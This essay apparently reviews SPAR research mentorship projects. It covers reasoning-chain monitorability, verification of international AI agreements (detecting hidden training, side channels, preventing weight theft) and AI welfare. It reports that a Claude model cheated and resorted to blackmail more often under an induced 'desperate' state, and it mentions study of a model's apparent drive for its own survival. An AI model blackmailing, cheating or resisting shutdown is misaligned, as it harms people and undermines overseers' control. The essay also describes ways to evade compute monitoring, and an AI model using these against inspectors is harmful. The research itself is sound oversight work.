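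The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Jose graded whether a chain was readable, whereas monitorability is about whether the chain reflects what the model is computing. A chain in flawless English can still leave out the real reason for an answer. Jose also tested finished models, and the improvement in the ICML paper comes early in training. The papers could both be right if chains first become more informative and later drift away from ordinary language. But with the R1 result in doubt, there is much less evidence for that later drift than there seemed to be in 2025.

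*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, from a workshop at the same conference, measures a different kind of legibility, which is how much a model's reasoning chain helps a weaker model. Across 85,000 chains from 12 models, the best-performing models ranked lowest on this measure. Their chains may be readable sentence by sentence but skip steps that a weaker reader needs, and a grader as capable as GPT-4o could easily miss these gaps. The gaps would matter in practice because a cheap monitor will often be weaker than the model it checks.

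## Projects on policy, security and AI welfare

SPAR announced the Fall 2025 projects without describing any of them individually, so the projects below come from the Spring 2025 and Spring 2026 lists. They show what mentors in these areas were working on just before and after the Fall round.

### From AI labs to international agreements

In Spring 2025, Deric Cheng and Justin Bullock had five mentees analyze how the US government might take control of AI labs. Convergence Analysis had already set out the idea in *Soft Nationalization*, which predicted, without recommending it, that the government would increase its control over the labs one measure at a time, as national security seemed to require, and would take them over completely only as a last resort.

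*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in the Cairo Review, traces wider public attention to the question of nationalization to early 2026, when the US Department of War and Anthropic clashed over military use of AI. The clash fits Convergence's prediction, but so would almost any new regulation, because Convergence expected the line between regulation and nationalization to blur. A sudden government takeover or a decision to leave the labs alone would count against the prediction.

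Aaron Scher's Spring 2025 team reviewed the state of AI development in China. One of its three mentees, Naci Cankaya, later wrote about how countries could check each other's AI work. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), Cankaya showed that inspectors can reproduce a model's output exactly if they know enough about how its operator set it up. They could then rerun a sample of a data center's declared work and look for discrepancies. The paper won the best-paper award at a workshop on technical AI governance. MIRI does not credit SPAR for the paper, so the program may only have helped Cankaya enter the field.

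By Spring 2026, checking compliance with international agreements had become a separate subject on SPAR's list. In one project abstract, Robi Rahman, a colleague of Scher's at MIRI, explained that nations won't accept limits on AI if they expect their rivals to cheat.

### What inspectors would have to check

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that, if the United States and China agreed to stop training more powerful models, inspectors would have to control any computing capacity large enough to break the agreement. They would have to stop anyone from acquiring that much capacity unnoticed, find any that already exists outside their control, and avoid losing any they already control. All of this gets harder if dangerous models come to need less computing power, because more people could then get enough of it to break the agreement.

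Several Spring 2026 projects addressed parts of the problem. Scher proposed to work out how inspectors should monitor chip production. Aidan O'Gara's project on the world's supply of AI hardware would help inspectors find undeclared chips. For declared chips, Scher proposed limiting how fast a group of chips can exchange data with the outside. This would hinder large-scale training more than ordinary use, because training a large model usually takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, while answering users' questions takes much less communication.

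Monitoring large clusters might not hinder training enough. Rahman simulated training spread over many clusters, each too small to trigger monitoring. According to MIRI's summary, such training could exceed 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the highest threshold in current regulation, using less than $4 billion of hardware. A government or a large company could afford that.

Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are doing. Rahman's Spring 2026 project was about whether inspectors could recognize training even when the operator disguises it. A few months later, Rahman and Tajdari answered this question in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), using readings chips already provide, such as power draw and temperature. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% against the most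 difficult disguises.

The classifier may be too inaccurate for a large data center even when the work is undisguised. It wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training work as training. If 10,000 chips were all doing permitted work, one round of readings would produce about 300 false alarms. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more training.

Monitoring large data centers would not by itself stop research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developing about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Inspectors would have a better chance later in the research, when developers need far more chips to find out which ideas are worth using, because many that work in small experiments fail at scale.

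Scher lists 28 measures that might help and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at exposing secret projects. Whistleblowing is cheap to encourage, and one model is the US financial regulator, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. International inspections have a less promising record. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets countries demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but none has ever done so.

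Scher thinks secret data centers are the hardest problem, especially if AI learns to do the research itself. A cheating government would then need chips but no human experts, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher also warns that governments could misuse some of the measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. This concern is serious because the list includes lie detectors and monitoring software on researchers' computers.

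### Information that leaks from chips

Policy and security projects overlap because inspectors can't rely on a chip's readings if its owner can tamper with them. SPAR counts both hardware for enforcing rules and the prevention of model theft as AI security. In Spring 2026, Scher offered a project on whether today's chips are secure enough to support an international agreement, perhaps with simple additions such as video cameras.

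A model's weights are the numbers its developer sets during training. Training can be very expensive, but anyone who steals the weights can run the model without paying for the training, and the developer can't see or restrict what they do with it. Theft could also undermine an agreement to limit AI research. Scher points out that a group that wanted to automate forbidden research would need only unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable enough model. Scher doubts that companies can protect their weights from a determined government.

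Information can leak through a side channel, a physical side effect of a device's operation that reveals something about what the device is doing. For example, a household's electricity use can show when people get up and when they go on vacation. Chips likewise draw varying amounts of power and give off heat, sound and radio waves as they compute.

Gabriel Kulp supervised projects on this in both spring rounds. The Spring 2025 project had five mentees and dealt with how side channels might allow weight theft or secret communication. The Spring 2026 project was about testing how much an observer could learn about the way people use a model. Such work is useful for defense because developers have to know about a leak before they can block it.

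Amir Nuriyev, one of the Spring 2025 mentees, later wrote a paper with Kulp on how much a language model's internal activity reveals about the text it processes. They produced it through the MATS fellowship, which lists it among its results. SPAR had first brought them together, but it is hard to say how much SPAR contributed to the paper.

Inspectors can use the same physics to determine what a chip is being used for. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and took five-second recordings. Their classifier used these to distinguish between training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Pivotal Research, another fellowship, supported the study.

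The probe belongs to the inspector, so the operator can't fake its readings in software, as they could with the built-in readings that Rahman and Tajdari used. But someone has to install the probe and probably stay on site to guard it. The study also covered only one chip, whereas Rahman and Tajdari tested nine types. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising training. Their classifier caught at least 99% of cases for three of them, even though it hadn't seen the disguise before. For the fourth, it caught 48% to 88%, until they added a rule that raised the rate to at least 98%. They presumably designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so it may not work as well against a new one.

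In Kulp's other Spring 2026 project, the team would build a prototype for using advanced models on computers with no network connection. The prototype would follow SL5, a proposed security standard meant to keep out even the most capable governments. Two other mentors offered SL5 projects in the same round, including one on developing the standard itself.

### Whether AI systems could have interests

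Fall 2025 probably had only a few AI welfare projects, since neither SPAR's calls for the round nor the Demo Day invitation from Topaz and colleagues mentioned the subject. *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*, a newsletter from early 2026, lists SPAR among the programs that train people in the field, but by then SPAR had published its six AI welfare projects for Spring 2026.

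Jeff Sebo of New York University co-led two of those six. One was to produce a report on how AI systems could become legal persons, able to hold rights and duties as companies do, and which routes to that status would be most disputed. The other was about whether AI systems should be able to own and spend money.

Arvo Munoz Moran of Rethink Priorities, a research institute, offered a project on estimating the probability that an AI system is conscious. The institute already had a statistical model that combines experts' assessments of the evidence, and mentees would test how much its results depend on its assumptions. Such models rest on Bayes' rule:

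odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the system is conscious ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not)

Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system is conscious, or odds of 1 to 9, and then sees behavior that is twice as likely from a conscious system as from one that isn't. The odds become 2 to 9, or 18%. Somebody who starts at 1% ends up at 2%. Four independent pieces of evidence of the same strength would take the first person to 64%. But if all four come from the model's imitation of human writing, they may be worth no more than one, and the probability would stay near 18%. Both the starting probability and the overlap between pieces of evidence are matters of judgment.

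### The case for studying it now, and the doubts

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that Sebo and other advocates argue that AI has a realistic chance of being conscious, and that it would matter morally if it were. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), people who wrongly see a mind in a machine may become dependent on it or let it manipulate them, while people who wrongly deny that a machine has a mind may do harm on a huge scale. Some precautions require few resources. Anthropic, for example, lets some of its models end persistently abusive conversations.

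Another reason for the legal projects is that people may demand rights for AI whether or not it is conscious. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) cites a survey of 3,500 Americans that found unexpectedly strong support for considering AI welfare. It would be better to think about AI's legal status before the issue becomes a political fight.

Skeptics doubt that anyone can get good evidence. Models learned to write from people, who constantly describe their feelings, so a model's claim to have feelings means little by itself. *The State of AI Consciousness Research* describes how Berg and colleagues tried to get around this by strengthening or weakening features associated with deception inside an open model. The model claimed to have experiences in 16% of its responses when they strengthened those features, and in 96% when they weakened them.

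These results count against the view that the model is simply lying to please its users, but a model that had absorbed the human habit of claiming consciousness might produce them too. By Bayes' rule, if consciousness and learned imitation predict the results about equally well, the results should barely change anyone's estimate of whether the model is conscious.

It is also unclear which entity would be conscious. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* contrasts the view that each conversation has its own subject with the view that the underlying model is the only subject. Sebo's projects would soon face this problem, because it is hard to see how a subject that exists only for one conversation would use a bank account.

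AI welfare can also conflict with AI safety. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* cites work by Sebo and others pointing out that many safety tests deceive the model about its situation, which might be wrong if the model has interests. It argues that safety researchers should care about welfare-like states anyway, because such states would affect what models do.

According to *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*, Anthropic's researchers found 171 patterns inside one of its Claude models that correspond to emotions and influence its behavior. The model cheated and resorted to blackmail more often when they induced the "desperate" pattern, and less often when they induced "calm". They did not conclude that the model feels anything. Evan Harris's Spring 2026 project, on whether a model's apparent concern for its own survival is a stable goal or role-play, could likewise help explain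 how models behave, even if no AI is ever conscious. But it would then be hard to distinguish from ordinary interpretability research.

### How to tell whether such projects succeed

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* could count how many extra questions its method got right. Legal analyses and policy frameworks have no such score, and the tests that exist depend on what the project produces.

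Some policy reports have an obvious user. Alex Mark's Spring 2026 project, for example, was about how a California state office should enforce a new AI law, so one could check whether the office adopted any of its advice. This would show the project's influence more than its quality, since officials can adopt bad advice and ignore good advice.

Verification research has no users until there is an agreement to verify, but other researchers can already test its parts by attacking them. Rahman and Tajdari invited others to try to fool their classifier, and Gargiulo and Kulp published all their recordings. Skilled attackers could test an SL5 prototype in much the same way. Their failure to break in would be encouraging, although a government might have better attackers.

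Sebo's legal report would be useful if its categories fit later disputes, but it may take years to find out whether they do. The consciousness estimates can't be checked against the right answer, because nobody knows it, but Munoz Moran's mentees could at least find out which assumptions affect the result most. If reasonable assumptions gave anything from 2% to 64%, as in the example above, policymakers would be unwise to rely on any single figure.
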